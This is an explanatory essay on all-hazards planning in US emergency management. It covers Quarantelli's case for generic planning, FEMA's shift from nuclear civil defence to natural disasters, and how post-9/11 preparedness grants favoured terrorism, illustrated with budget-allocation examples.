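# All-hazards planning in emergency management and health security, and what it suggests about bundling AI risks

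## What all-hazards planning is and how it can misallocate effort

All-hazards planning means preparing for every kind of emergency through one common set of plans, organisations and skills. An office that works this way might use the same trained staff, operations centre and budget for hurricanes, terrorist attacks and epidemics. The staff and the centre can serve in any of these emergencies, but a million dollars spent on raising houses above flood level cannot also buy anthrax vaccine. Even when the office plans for these threats together, someone still has to decide how much money each one gets. Policymakers who want to put AI catastrophe and lesser AI harms on one agenda face a similar question.

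In the United States, several bodies share the decision. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) has been the federal government's lead agency for disasters since 1979, according to FEMA's *The Federal Emergency Management Agency* (2010). It is part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which Congress created in 2002 after the September 11 attacks. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) handles the federal side of health emergencies and keeps the Strategic National Stockpile, a reserve of medical countermeasures (drugs, vaccines, tests and protective supplies).

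Congress funds all of them and can attach conditions to the money. Within those limits, the HHS Secretary, advised by an interagency group, chooses which threats the Strategic National Stockpile should cover and what to buy (Wyatt, *The Strategic National Stockpile*, 2023). For local governments, FEMA's *Comprehensive Preparedness Guide 201* sets out a four-step risk assessment that should help them work out which capabilities they need. But Birkland argued in *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era* (2009) that federal funding priorities had drawn local planners towards terrorist incidents and away from more likely natural disasters.

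### Hazards, phases and capabilities

What all-hazards planning covers depends on who defines "hazard". The U.S. Code defines a hazard as an emergency or disaster resulting from a natural disaster or from "an accidental or man-caused event", so it covers bombings as well as floods. Its list of natural disasters includes hurricanes, drought and fire but doesn't name disease, which could fall only under the closing phrase "other catastrophe". Preparation for epidemics rests mainly on separate health legislation. *Hazard*, an entry in the official glossary of the United Nations disaster agency, UNDRR, defines a hazard as a process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause death, damage or disruption, but excludes armed conflict.

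Emergency managers divide their work into four phases, which Congress set out in FEMA's governing law in the U.S. Code:

- Mitigation is sustained action to reduce long-term risk to people and property, such as moving houses off a floodplain.
- Preparedness is planning, training and building up the emergency management profession.
- Response is the emergency operation itself: positioning crews and supplies, evacuating people, feeding and sheltering them, restoring critical services.
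- Recovery is rebuilding, so that people, businesses and governments can function on their own again and withstand the next hazard.

Response capacity transfers between threats more easily than mitigation does. A field kitchen is as useful after a bombing as after a storm, but mitigation of natural hazards consists largely of building codes and land-use rules. Birkland acknowledged that blast-resistant construction is a fair equivalent for attacks, but he pointed out that most of the work of stopping terrorists belongs to police and intelligence agencies, which have powers that FEMA and local emergency managers lack. An emergency agency that shifts its attention from floods to attacks may therefore drop flood mitigation and have little similar work to replace it with.

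In practice, an all-hazards plan has a common core with additions. FEMA's main planning guide, *Developing and Maintaining Emergency Operations Plans* (2021), describes a base plan with annexes, and FEMA publishes other guides for particular functions, hazards and threats. The core relies on shared capacity, meaning staff, equipment, plans or skills that help against several threats. Some of the additions call for threat-specific capacity, which helps against only one threat, as an anthrax vaccine does. Congress wrote the same division into law in *6 USC 314*, which requires the FEMA Administrator to coordinate a "risk-based, all-hazards strategy" that builds both common capabilities and unique ones for the incidents "that pose the greatest risk to the Nation". An official who spends more on one threat than on another is following this provision if the risk justifies it.

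### Quarantelli's case for generic planning

Much of the research case for this approach comes from E. L. Quarantelli, a sociologist at the University of Delaware's Disaster Research Center. His *Twenty Criteria for Evaluating Disaster Planning and Managing* (1994) draws on about four decades of work by social scientists. One criterion is that planning should be generic rather than "agent specific", where an agent is the physical cause of a disaster. He found that in many countries, separate groups planned for chemical accidents, nuclear plants and floods.

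Quarantelli argued that people and organisations respond to different disasters in similar ways, even though hazards such as floods and high-rise fires differ physically. He wrote that the same things make residents believe a warning and leave their homes whether the threat is a cyclone, a chemical spill or radioactive fallout, so one warning system can serve for all of them. After any kind of disaster, ordinary survivors carry out most of the initial search and rescue, the less seriously injured tend to get treatment first, and some hospitals are likely to be poorly used. Planners who know these patterns can prepare for them once instead of separately for each hazard.

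Quarantelli also thought that the physical label was a poor guide to the differences that matter. Most earthquakes and most explosions arrive without warning, which gives them something in common for a planner, whereas agents that share the label "chemical" may explode, burn, asphyxiate or pollute. He would sort disasters by features such as predictability, speed of onset, warning time, duration and destructive potential. An earlier paper from the same centre, *Different Types Of Disasters And Planning Implications* (1991), stated the underlying idea more generally, describing disasters as social occasions rather than physical happenings.

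Quarantelli concluded from this that one organisation should coordinate planning for every kind of disaster, with special provisions where a particular hazard requires them, such as decontaminating an irradiated area. He expected such planning to cost less, avoid duplication and gaps, and make the response more efficient. He also argued that groups that care about different disasters can combine into a more powerful political constituency for preparedness than any of them would form alone.

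The evidence is good, but it mostly covers behaviour and organisation during natural and technological disasters in developed countries. Applying it to deliberate attacks requires a further argument. Birkland argued that attacks and natural disasters have similar consequences, and that emergency managers can handle both with minor changes in doctrine and tactics.

Quarantelli's generic planning covers different causes of disaster, but he did not think that practice on frequent small events would prepare anyone for the largest ones. He rejected the idea that a disaster is just a large accident. Researchers counted 346 organisations at the scene of one large fire near Nanticoke, Canada, in 1990, far more than any fire department meets in its daily work. Habits that work well every day can also do harm. Fire crews train to arrive and act fast, which is right for a burning house but can turn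 a small release of an unidentified chemical into a large one. Quarantelli thought catastrophes differ from disasters as much as disasters differ from everyday emergencies, and he called them "a qualitative jump" in *Catastrophes Are Different from Disasters*, written after Hurricane Katrina.

The argument also doesn't establish how much to spend on each threat. If one siren works for both cyclones and chemical releases, that is a reason to buy one siren instead of two, but the buyer still needs to know how often each threat occurs and how many people it kills. In 2005, US auditors found that 30 of 36 planned capabilities applied to both terrorism and other disasters, but officials still had to choose how much of each capability to buy. The political advantage is limited in the same way, because a broad constituency may win a larger budget but its members then have to divide it.

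### Plans, budgets and mandates

People use "all-hazards" to describe plans, budgets and mandates, which are easy to confuse. An all-hazards plan sets out how to respond to whatever happens. An all-hazards budget is money that the recipient may spend on any hazard. An all-hazards mandate is a legal duty to deal with every hazard. A county can have an all-hazards plan and mandate even though most of its grant money must be spent on equipment for chemical and biological attacks.

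Mandates vary in emphasis. The U.S. Code gives FEMA the primary mission of protecting the country from "all hazards, including natural disasters, acts of terrorism, and other man-made disasters", without ranking them. The mission of its parent department, DHS, begins with three items on terrorism: preventing attacks, reducing the country's vulnerability to them, and limiting the damage from those that occur. Natural crises come in the fourth item, among the functions of the agencies that DHS absorbed. The fifth requires DHS to ensure that functions not directly related to securing the homeland "are not diminished or neglected" unless Congress explicitly legislates otherwise. Legislators evidently foresaw that such functions might suffer, but the list sets no funding amount or minimum share for them, which makes a breach hard to prove.

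Plans can also favor one type of hazard. Birkland argued that after September 11 the federal government replaced an all-hazards framework with a homeland security framework, which it then applied to all hazards. He called the distinction subtle but important. Planners who start from attack scenarios can produce a plan that covers every hazard but may still serve a hurricane-prone county badly.

The Stockpile's mandate is also broad. Under the U.S. Code it exists to protect health "in the event of a bioterrorist attack or other public health emergency", and Wyatt listed hurricanes, floods and COVID-19 among the occasions for its use. The law also requires the HHS Secretary to review the contents every year. For each new purchase, the Secretary must identify the threat it addresses and assess whether the government could meet that threat in a way that makes better use of the Stockpile's resources.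 This test is demanding, but it only compares ways of meeting the same threat. An anthrax vaccine could pass it every year even if spending the same money on respirators for an influenza pandemic would have saved more lives.

### Dilution, capture and misallocation

Dilution occurs when a threat loses attention or money because others have joined its agenda. Capture occurs when one threat or interest takes most of a nominally shared budget or agenda. Neither is necessarily bad, since a threat may warrant less money or most of it. Resources are misallocated when moving some of them from one threat to another would reduce expected harm, which is the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability.

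An invented example shows how far apart these ideas can be. An office prepares for two threats. In any year there is a 1 in 5 chance of a hurricane that would kill 500 people and a 1 in 100 chance of an attack that would kill 10,000. Each threat therefore costs 100 expected deaths a year. Preparation reduces the toll, with diminishing returns:

| Annual spending on the threat | Extra hurricane deaths averted per year | Extra attack deaths averted per year |
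|---|---|---|
| First $10 million | 30 | 10 |
| Second $10 million | 20 | 7 |
| Third $10 million | 12 | 4 |
| Fourth $10 million | 8 | 2 |
| Fifth $10 million | 5 | 1 |
| Sixth $10 million | 3 | 1 |

With $60 million a year, the office averts the most expected deaths by choosing the six largest figures in the table. Four are in the hurricane column and two in the attack column, so hurricanes get $40 million and attacks get $20 million, which averts 87 expected deaths. An even split would avert 83, and the reverse split would avert 73. The two threats are equally deadly in expectation, but equal spending would be a misallocation because money does more against hurricanes.

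These results assume that the chance of an attack is 1 in 100. If the true chance is 1 in 10, every figure in the attack column becomes ten times larger, and the six best purchases include four against attacks and two against hurricanes. The reversed split, which led to 14 more deaths a year under the old estimate, is then the best one. Spending shares alone therefore cannot prove misallocation. Anyone who alleges it relies on a probability estimate, and such estimates are weak for rare attacks. Birkland, who believed that the possibility of catastrophic terrorism was distorting federal decisions, also wrote that the risk of terrorism "is not yet well understood".

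Shares can also mislead more simply, because a programme's share of the budget can fall while its funding rises. Under the 1 in 100 estimate, the best split gives hurricanes $40 million, or 67 percent of the budget. If Congress raised the budget to $100 million after an attack somewhere, with $50 million for each threat, the hurricane programme's share would fall to 50 percent while its funding rose to $50 million. Hurricane planners could truthfully report either change. The office would avert 99 expected deaths, more than before, but the split would be slightly off because the fifth $10 million for attacks would avert one death, while the same sum would avert three if it went to hurricanes. If the budget instead shrank to $40 million, with $30 million for hurricanes, their share would rise to 75 percent while their funding fell by a quarter.

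Shared capacity complicates the accounts further. Suppose the office in the original $60 million problem can also buy a $10 million warning system that averts nine hurricane deaths and six attack deaths a year, in addition to those its other spending averts. The system averts fewer hurricane deaths than the third $10 million of hurricane spending, which averts 12, and fewer attack deaths than the first $10 million of attack spending, which averts 10. But its combined benefit of 15 is greater than either, and buying it instead of the second $10 million of attack spending raises the office's total from 87 to 95. This is a numerical version of Quarantelli's argument from cost. The office now spends $40 million on hurricanes alone, $10 million on attacks alone and $10 million on the warning system. Attacks take a third of the budget if the system is booked under attacks, and a sixth if it is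 booked under hurricanes.

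## Civil defence, FEMA and the priority of nuclear war, 1950 to 2001

American all-hazards planning grew out of civil defence, the effort to protect civilians from enemy attack. In 1948 Russell Hopley, who ran civil defence planning for the Secretary of Defense, proposed a peacetime organisation that would work in natural disasters even if war never came. In *Reputation and Federal Emergency Preparedness Agencies, 1948-2003*, Patrick Roberts (2004) regards this as an early all-hazards proposal that the Cold War soon pushed aside.

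The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, and the Korean War began in 1950. Congress passed the Federal Civil Defense Act and a general disaster relief law that year, but the agencies responsible for preparedness concentrated on nuclear attack. Civil defence spending was between $100 million and $300 million (in 1977 dollars) in most years between 1951 and 1973, but reached nearly $600 million in 1961, during the Berlin crisis.

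### Dual use

State and local officials ran much of the civil defence programme, and they dealt with floods and storms far more often than with enemy attacks. Lucie (2019), who argued for reviving civil defence in *How FEMA Could Lose America's Next Great War*, wrote that these officials were already trying in the 1950s to get the programme's money and equipment for natural disasters. Under the compromise that became known as "dual use", the same resources would serve in a nuclear war or a flood.

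Congress accepted dual use but gave priority to preparing for nuclear attack. In 1976 it recognised that civil defence organisations could help in natural disasters "without adversely affecting the basic civil defense objectives" of the 1950 Act. In 1980 it required the programme to be adaptable to peacetime emergencies, but kept its original purpose. Until 1993 the law allowed officials to spend civil defence funds on natural disasters only if this did not detract from preparing for an attack.

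These terms probably helped civil defence to survive. By the 1970s its funding had settled at around $100 million a year, because Soviet missiles could arrive within minutes and many strategists thought that protecting the population was futile. Few members of the public were involved either. Roberts's *Private Choices, Public Harms* cites some studies from the period which estimated that only 4.5 percent of citizens took part. Dual use gave governors and county officials a reason to support a programme whose main purpose interested few of them. It is hard to tell how much their support helped, since the programme also had defenders in the bureaucracy and on congressional committees.

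### FEMA's founding

In a 1978 report, the National Governors' Association complained that the federal government had scattered responsibility for emergencies across many agencies. The governors asked for "comprehensive emergency management", a single policy covering mitigation, preparedness, response and recovery. They also wanted one federal agency to run it, with matching agencies in the states. *Coping with Catastrophe* (1993), a National Academy of Public Administration study that Congress ordered after Hurricane Andrew, treats the governors' report as a landmark.

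President Jimmy Carter created FEMA in 1979, largely in response. He hoped that a single agency could weigh the costs and benefits of different approaches to disasters, as an all-hazards budget requires. But to avoid a fight in Congress, he moved more than 100 programmes into FEMA along with their political appointees, and some 20 congressional committees kept their stakes in them. One participant compared the result to making a cake with the milk still in its bottle and the flour still in its sack. A director who wanted to move money from one hazard to another could expect resistance from the appointees and committees that stood to lose it.

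FEMA's first director, John Macy, emphasised what the programmes had in common. Under him the agency began work on the Integrated Emergency Management System, which it introduced in 1983. It centred on functions such as direction, control and warning, which every emergency requires, "from small isolated events to the ultimate emergency—war". This resembles Quarantelli's generic planning, but he doubted that preparing for small events would equip anyone for the largest ones.

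Scholars disagree about how much this kind of planning owed to nuclear war. Andrew Lakoff, a social scientist at the University of Southern California, and his co-author Stephen Collier think it owed a great deal. In Limn, they described how Cold War planners used digital computers to model what a nuclear attack would do to the systems a society depends on, then looked for ways to make those systems less vulnerable. Lakoff found older roots in interwar theories of how to disrupt the vital points of an enemy's industry by bombing, according to USC Dornsife's *‘Historically inclined’ anthropologists trace the evolution of US emergency risk assessment*. An essay published by the Social Science Research Council after Hurricane Katrina defines "preparedness" as both an ethos and a set of techniques for acting on an uncertain and possibly catastrophic future.

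Roberts argues that the all-hazards idea existed in 1948, that nuclear fear displaced it, and that emergency managers later revived it. The other history holds that nuclear planning produced the all-hazards approach. Each has good evidence for part of the answer. Flood planners can borrow nuclear planners' methods of modelling damage without leaving them worse off, but the two groups compete for money and staff, and on that point the record of the 1980s supports Roberts.

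### How much of FEMA served nuclear war

Ronald Reagan's first FEMA director, Louis Giuffrida, took office in 1981 and asked the agency's lawyers whether he could rename it the Office of Civil Defense, but he could not. FEMA then proposed a seven-year, $4.2 billion plan to revive civil defence, but Congress was unwilling to pay for it. The White House soon lost enthusiasm too. The Heritage Foundation's *Is Ronald Reagan Abandoning Civil Defense?* reports that the White House budget office later proposed cutting civil defence funding from $181 million to $119 million, when FEMA had asked for $285 million. Giuffrida resigned in 1985 after becoming the subject of a federal fraud investigation.

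While plans to evacuate and shelter the public were short of money, FEMA was building a secret system to keep the government running after a nuclear attack. Most Americans learned of its scale in February 1993, when Cox Newspapers published a six-month investigation. Cox found that from 1982 to 1991 FEMA had spent more than $1.3 billion on wartime communications for government leaders and nearly $1.6 billion on related national security programmes (Stars and Stripes, 1993). The Roanoke Times' *Disaster Agency Focused Mainly on Nuclear War* reported that FEMA had spent "most of its time and money" on the $1.3 billion programme, which included a fleet of 300 vehicles in five mobile units, and that 20 members of Congress knew about it.

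The budget figures don't support that last claim, at least for money. The secret programme's $1.3 billion over ten years averages $130 million a year. That is about 24 percent of FEMA's 1993 budget without disaster relief, which was $535 million out of a total of $827 million. Including the related programmes raises the average to $290 million a year, or 54 percent. "Most" is therefore right only if all the national security programmes are counted and disaster relief is left out. This is a rough check, because FEMA's budget changed over the decade and some secret spending may not have appeared in the published totals.

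The best official figures come from the National Academy of Public Administration, two of whose staff received security clearances for the study. In fiscal 1993 the National Preparedness Directorate, which handled most of the classified work, had about 38 percent of FEMA's staff and 27 percent of its budget, again excluding disaster relief. Excluding it is reasonable, since that money pays for damage after the event, but including it brings the total budget to $827 million and lowers the directorate's share to about 17 percent. The figures also exclude civil defence work elsewhere in the agency. Lucie added that work and other military-related duties, and concluded that together they all occupied nearly half of FEMA.

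The number of security clearances at FEMA overstates how many of its staff did classified work. In November 1992 an internal board counted nearly 1,900 clearances, enough for about two-thirds of the staff, but by Lucie's count less than a third of employees worked in classified posts. The board recommended a cut to around 300, which was slow to come. By August 1993 the total had risen slightly, to 1,947, according to the National Performance Review's *Federal Emergency Management Agency*, part of the Clinton administration's study of how to reform government.

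The same reviewers wrote that the national security mission had "dominated the agency for a very long time". The budget shares support that as a description of the mission's influence, but they are weaker evidence that it had captured the agency. Whether the money was misallocated depends on how likely a nuclear war was in the 1980s and how many lives FEMA's programmes would have saved in one. A system for moving officials around the country might have preserved a functioning government, but it would have sheltered very few civilians.

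### Hurricane Andrew

Hurricane Andrew struck south Florida on August 24, 1992, causing about $30 billion in damage and leaving 160,000 people homeless. Three days later Kate Hale, who directed emergency preparedness in Dade County, asked at a press conference, "Where the hell is the cavalry on this one?" President George H. W. Bush sent nearly 20,000 troops and put his transportation secretary in charge of the recovery.

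Critics blamed FEMA's nuclear mission. In a Hoover Institution essay written after Katrina, Roberts said that FEMA's national security division controlled advanced satellite phones while the hurricane team, whose communications were down, bought walkie-talkies from Radio Shack. Disaster employees told the National Performance Review that their colleagues in National Preparedness had done very little to help, and those colleagues replied that nobody had asked them.

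However, the National Academy of Public Administration found that National Preparedness had sent communications equipment and people to Florida, as it had after Hurricane Hugo in 1989. In January 1993, Congress's auditors made the more careful criticism that FEMA had not fully used the directorate's assets, partly because the federal response plan contained no procedures for using them in natural disasters. The directorate had a model that reportedly estimated Andrew's damage to within 10 percent, but the model was untested and nobody had arranged to give its results to the relief teams.

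The law was another obstacle. In July 1992, six weeks before the storm, FEMA's general counsel had advised that the Civil Defense Act gave the agency no authority to mount a federal response to a natural catastrophe. Dual use was designed to let state and local governments draw on civil defence, and it worked less well for FEMA itself. Equipment such as satellite phones can be shared only if the people who need it know it exists and have permission to use it.

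FEMA would have struggled even with better access to the equipment. The local police, firefighters and emergency managers who were supposed to report what they needed were themselves victims of the storm, so for days no one could assess the damage. The disaster relief fund was too low until Congress added to it. William Cumming, a lawyer who spent two decades at FEMA, told Roberts that the agency had been lending out its national security assets since 1984 and that the secretive divisions were an easy scapegoat. He thought FEMA's real problem was having too few people and too little money for both of its missions.

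### Witt's FEMA

In February 1993 the Academy's panel urged a shift from national security to "domestic emergency management using an all-hazards approach". It wanted the Defense Department to take over the main nuclear responsibilities, and it suggested that the President consider abolishing FEMA if reform failed. President Bill Clinton's new FEMA director, James Lee Witt, had run emergency services in Arkansas and was the first to come from a state emergency agency.

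Witt eliminated the National Preparedness Directorate, and FEMA reassigned more than 100 defence and security staff. When the Midwest flooded in the summer of 1993, he sent communications vehicles that the agency had reserved for national security. That year Congress removed the restriction on using civil defence funds for natural disasters, and in 1994 it repealed the Civil Defense Act. According to Roberts, $146 million authorised under the Act and another $50 million in defence-related funds moved to natural disaster and all-hazards programmes.

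Witt justified these changes by appealing to all-hazards planning, an idea that had once helped civil defence. He took it to mean giving priority to programmes that were useful in many kinds of disaster. Officials had invoked dual use to defend nuclear programmes that also helped in floods, but Witt's rule gave them a reason to cut programmes that helped only in a nuclear war. Because the rule ranked programmes by versatility rather than by how much they reduced expected harm, a specialised programme could rank below a versatile one even if it would save more lives.

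The "all hazards" label made the cuts easier to defend, but the end of the Cold War was probably the larger cause. The Soviet Union had collapsed in 1991, and the congressional armed services committees had lost interest in civil defence. Moving money away from nuclear war was a reasonable response to a lower risk, but the label was no guide to how much to move. A Defense Department official made a similar point to FEMA in May 1993, writing that it mattered little whether "all hazards" included attacks, and that the important questions were which preparations the government would commit to and how it would fund them.

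About two years after the reorganisation, Witt reported that FEMA had only 4.5 positions left for preparing the country's resources for a national security emergency, according to Lucie. CNA's *Civil Defense in the 21st Century* (2026) found that American preparedness still has an all-hazards framework but no distinct planning scenarios for military attack by another state.

Natural disasters gained priority under Witt, who created a directorate for mitigation and in 1997 started Project Impact, which helped communities reduce their risks before a disaster. About 250 communities had joined by January 2001, according to the Illinois Times. FEMA's reputation recovered so well that Clinton called it one of the most popular agencies in government. Roberts acknowledged that some of that popularity came from spending, because presidents declared more disasters after 1993 and more aid followed.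 Witt was also lucky that no catastrophic disaster struck during his eight years. The Heritage Foundation argued in 2005 that FEMA had never had the resources for a disaster on the scale of Katrina, even in its supposed golden age.

Terrorism received less attention, although bombers attacked the World Trade Center in 1993 and a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995. A longtime FEMA employee told Roberts that Witt had "reduced the importance of some hazards at the expense of others". A former civil defence official recalled that he twice asked Witt to take on training for emergency crews who might face terrorist attacks, and that Witt refused both times. But Witt said he had asked Attorney General Janet Reno to transfer the Justice Department's preparedness office to FEMA, and that she had said no.

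Either way, the training went to other departments. Between 1998 and 2001, the Hart-Rudman Commission, a federal panel on national security, looked for an agency on which to build domestic defence and saw FEMA as the natural choice. But the commission's research director, Frank Hoffman, recalled that FEMA would have needed significant resources and a "culture shock". FEMA was still mainly a natural disaster agency at the time of the September 11 attacks, and it became part of DHS in 2003.

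## Terrorism's share of preparedness funding, 2001 to 2005

Congress responded to the September 11 attacks with large grants for first responders (police, firefighters, medical crews and emergency managers). Over the next four years the federal government awarded state and local governments $11.3 billion, mainly to prepare for terrorism. President George W. Bush made all-hazards preparedness national policy in 2003, but Congress had already tied most of the money to terrorism, and his directives left those conditions in place.

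### How an all-hazards policy came with terrorism grants

The conditions go back to the USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001, which authorised grants to help states and localities prepare for terrorist acts. What became the State Homeland Security Grant Program was run by the Office for Domestic Preparedness, which the Justice Department had set up in 1998 to train and equip local crews for attacks with weapons of mass destruction. The office moved into DHS in 2003. Its grants rose from $436 million in fiscal 2002 to $3.05 billion in fiscal 2003, according to *Homeland Security* (Jenkins, 2005), testimony for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

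Bush issued his two directives after this funding had begun. In Homeland Security Presidential Directive 5 (HSPD-5), issued in February 2003, he ordered DHS to create a single system for managing incidents of any cause and one "all-discipline, all-hazards plan" for the federal response. From fiscal 2005, states had to adopt the system to receive federal preparedness money.

In HSPD-8, issued in December 2003, Bush asked for a national all-hazards preparedness goal that would balance the threat and magnitude of attacks and other disasters against the resources needed to deal with them. But his instructions on grants emphasized terrorism and set no minimum share for natural disasters. He told agencies to allocate money according to population, critical infrastructure and "other significant risk factors, particularly terrorism threats", and said the grants should build capacity for "major events,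 especially terrorism" rather than support normal local operations.

HSPD-8 can't have caused the surge in terrorism grants, since the biggest increase came in fiscal 2003, which ended before President Bush signed the directive. But its emphasis on terrorism gave DHS no reason to resist the conditions in the grant laws. In its guidance, DHS told states and localities to use the money mostly to prepare for attacks.

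The same conditions shaped training. Alabama officials told the House committee that wrote *A Failure of Initiative*, a report on Hurricane Katrina, that they took part in about 50 exercises a year. They said Department of Homeland Security (DHS) funding rules required nearly all of these to involve a terrorist threat. Alabama's risk profile included terrorism, but its emergency managers thought natural disasters were much more likely. Alabama's experience doesn't establish a national pattern, since DHS funded 525 exercises in 2004, according to White House performance data. But DHS's exercise doctrine also emphasized terrorism. The preface to its *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2004) starts from the national priorities of preventing attacks and reducing vulnerability to terrorism.

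An exercise built around a terrorist attack is still useful to a state prone to hurricanes, because crews can practise evacuation, shelter and communications under almost any scenario. The House committee noted that the weapon in some exercises might be little more than a pretext. But such an exercise leaves out conditions specific to hurricanes, such as flooded roads or several days of warning.

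### GAO's audit of July 2005

GAO's *Homeland Security* (2005) is the most detailed contemporary study of this emphasis. The audit is dated July and was released in August, a few weeks before Katrina. The leaders of a House subcommittee had asked how far DHS was considering every type of emergency. From May 2004 to May 2005, GAO reviewed DHS's plans, budgets and grant laws, and interviewed federal officials and professional associations. It also held structured interviews with 69 first responder departments in 31 localities across ten states.

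GAO chose the places for variety rather than at random, so findings from the 69 departments can't be generalized to the tens of thousands of jurisdictions eligible for grants. Many departments also skipped some questions. The interviews are therefore weak evidence of how common the complaints were, though they are good evidence that the complaints existed. These limits don't apply to the documents and budget figures.

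DHS had begun its planning with 15 scenarios from the White House's Homeland Security Council. Twelve were attacks, including a nuclear bomb, anthrax, nerve agent, contaminated food and a cyberattack. The other three were an earthquake, a hurricane and an influenza pandemic. The list omitted industrial accidents and floods, the country's most frequent natural disaster. DHS explained that the Council had left out events if tested response capabilities already existed for them or another scenario would cover their demands.

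Some state and local officials objected that the list of scenarios didn't reflect risk. DHS officials agreed, but said it wasn't meant to. They had considered consequences rather than probabilities because the likelihood of an attack was so uncertain, and they wanted the scenarios to show the full range of tasks responders might face. From the scenarios, DHS identified more than 1,600 tasks, classed about 300 as critical, and grouped those into 36 capabilities.

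This is a fair defence of the scenarios as a way to list capabilities, since planning for twelve varied attacks will identify most of the tasks that a flood would require. But the list doesn't show which gaps to fill first, and GAO said it was unclear how DHS would decide that after choosing scenarios without regard to their likelihood. DHS planned to have a system for setting priorities by October 2008. Until then, GAO wrote, DHS was running its grants "without a solid risk-based decision framework".

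The scenarios also became the foundation of the National Exercise Program, according to the Heritage Foundation's *National Disaster Planning Slowed by Inadequate Interagency Process*. If exercises covered each scenario equally often, four out of five would be for attacks.

GAO found that 30 of the 36 capabilities applied to all hazards, including all 21 for response, such as search and rescue, and all three for recovery. DHS officials estimated that about 80 percent of the tasks would be needed in any scenario. One expert described the work at the Pentagon on September 11 as five familiar routines: handling a plane crash, a building fire, a collapsed structure, a crime scene and a crowd. Quarantelli had made much the same argument for generic planning a decade earlier.

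GAO's count somewhat overstates how much a terrorism grant would help in a hurricane. GAO treated bomb disposal as an all-hazards capability because police deal with explosives in ordinary crime. It included decontamination after an attack with weapons of mass destruction because DHS had combined it with cleaning up hazardous materials. Both have uses outside terrorism, but neither does much to rescue people stranded by a flood. The count also gives a $1 million capability the same weight as a $1 billion one.

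Five of the six terrorism-specific capabilities made up DHS's entire "prevention" category. They covered detecting dangerous materials, investigating terrorism, and collecting, sharing and analyzing intelligence. GAO reasoned that police with good intelligence might stop an attack, but that there is no known way to stop an earthquake or a hurricane.

That is true, but the result also follows from DHS's definition of prevention as stopping terrorists. Mitigation, which can prevent much of a hurricane's damage, had no category of its own. GAO found that many tasks in the sixth terrorism-specific capability, protecting critical infrastructure from attack, were traditional mitigation.

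In the interviews, 31 of the 39 departments that answered the question disagreed that DHS's training, exercises and grants focused on all hazards. Thirty-seven of the 69 departments wanted more freedom to spend grants on events that were more likely in their areas. Sixty-one reported that their own emergency plans covered all hazards, which suggests that many departments were planning for a wider range of events than their funding was meant for.

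### Where the money went

DHS had five grant programmes for first responders worth more than $100 million in fiscal 2005. GAO classed three as terrorism programmes and two as all-hazards ones, along with some smaller grants:

| Programme | Fiscal 2005 funding | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| State Homeland Security Grant Program | about $1.1 billion | Preparing states and localities for terrorist acts |
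| Urban Area Security Initiative | $885 million | Preparing high-threat cities for terrorism |
| Law Enforcement Terrorism Prevention Program | $400 million | Helping police to prevent attacks |
| Assistance to Firefighters Grant | $715 million | Protecting the public and fire crews from fire and related hazards |
| Emergency Management Performance Grant | $180 million | Planning and mitigation for many hazards |
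| Smaller all-hazards grants | $65 million | Volunteers, medical response and other work |

The terrorism programmes received almost $2.4 billion and the all-hazards programmes about $960 million, so terrorism received about 71 percent of the total. In fiscal 2001 the state programme had received about $109 million and the forerunner of the urban programme about $21 million, so the two together grew about fifteenfold in four years. GAO found that all-hazards funding also rose substantially, but more slowly. On these totals, the share for natural disasters and fires therefore fell.

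Nearly three-quarters of the all-hazards money in 2005 went to fire departments. The Emergency Management Performance Grant, which supports the state and local offices that plan evacuations and shelters, accounted for only about 5 percent of all the grant money in the table.

Those offices may have lost funding outright. History News Network's *Desert, Storm*, an excerpt from an article in Slate, reports that FEMA's main grants for state and local emergency management fell from $270 million to $180 million between September 11, 2001 and August 2004, and funds for disaster mitigation fell by half. These cuts can be reconciled with GAO's findings if the fire grants grew by more than the emergency managers' grants shrank.

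States also had to match the emergency management grant dollar for dollar, while the terrorism grants required no state money, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Fiscal Year 2005 Homeland Security Grant Program*. A governor with a tight budget could therefore get terrorism equipment more cheaply than hurricane planners. However, the emergency management grant was the only one in that group of programmes that could pay regular salaries.

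By 2005 the Office for Domestic Preparedness was awarding $3.3 billion a year, but its growth since 2002 overstates the rise in terrorism spending because the total includes the fire and emergency management grants, which DHS had moved into the office. The rise was also uneven. According to Jenkins's figures, the state programme peaked at $2.07 billion in fiscal 2003 and fell by nearly half over the next two years, while the urban grants kept growing. For fiscal 2006 Bush requested about $2.6 billion for terrorism programmes and $720 million for all-hazards ones, which would have widened the gap again.

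### The 0.75 percent state minimum

The PATRIOT Act also guaranteed each state at least 0.75 percent of the money. The District of Columbia and Puerto Rico had the same minimum, and four smaller territories were guaranteed 0.25 percent each. These guarantees add up to 40 percent of the programme's funding. Congress did not specify how to divide the rest, so DHS divided it by population.

In fiscal 2005 Wyoming received $18.00 per resident from the State Homeland Security Grant Program and New York received $2.57, according to the Congressional Research Service. Close to nine-tenths of Wyoming's $9 million came from the guarantee. These figures exclude the urban grants, which DHS distributed by threat, population and critical infrastructure, and which gave New York City alone about $214 million. Even with every grant in the group included, New York State received $15.54 per resident and Wyoming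 $27.80.

The 9/11 Commission recommended in 2004 that Congress distribute the money strictly by risk and vulnerability, and warned against letting it become "general revenue sharing". Both houses passed bills that would have taken some account of risk while keeping a guaranteed minimum, but the final law omitted these provisions. Critics of the Commission's proposal doubted that DHS could measure the risks well enough, and thought that terrorists might respond to better security in one city by attacking another.

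The dispute over how to divide terrorism money between places also affected preparedness for other hazards. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2005 Appropriations for First Responder Preparedness* (2006) reports that many states relied on these grants to prepare for natural hazards as well as attacks. A formula based purely on terrorism risk would have sent more money to likely targets and left some states with less for floods and storms. The guarantee was a poor way to fight terrorism, but it partly made up for the lack of general preparedness money in places terrorists were unlikely to attack.

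### FEMA inside DHS

FEMA lost control of preparedness over the same period. In 2002 Bush proposed that FEMA run all terrorism preparedness within the new Department of Homeland Security (DHS). Congress instead split the work between FEMA and the Office for Domestic Preparedness, which had close ties to the police. In 2003 FEMA went from being an independent agency to a small part of a department of about 180,000 people, and its director lost the cabinet status he had held in practice. Tierney (2005), in *Recent Developments in U.S. Homeland Security Policies and Their Implications*, pointed out that FEMA was the only part of DHS specifically charged with reducing losses from disasters other than terrorism.

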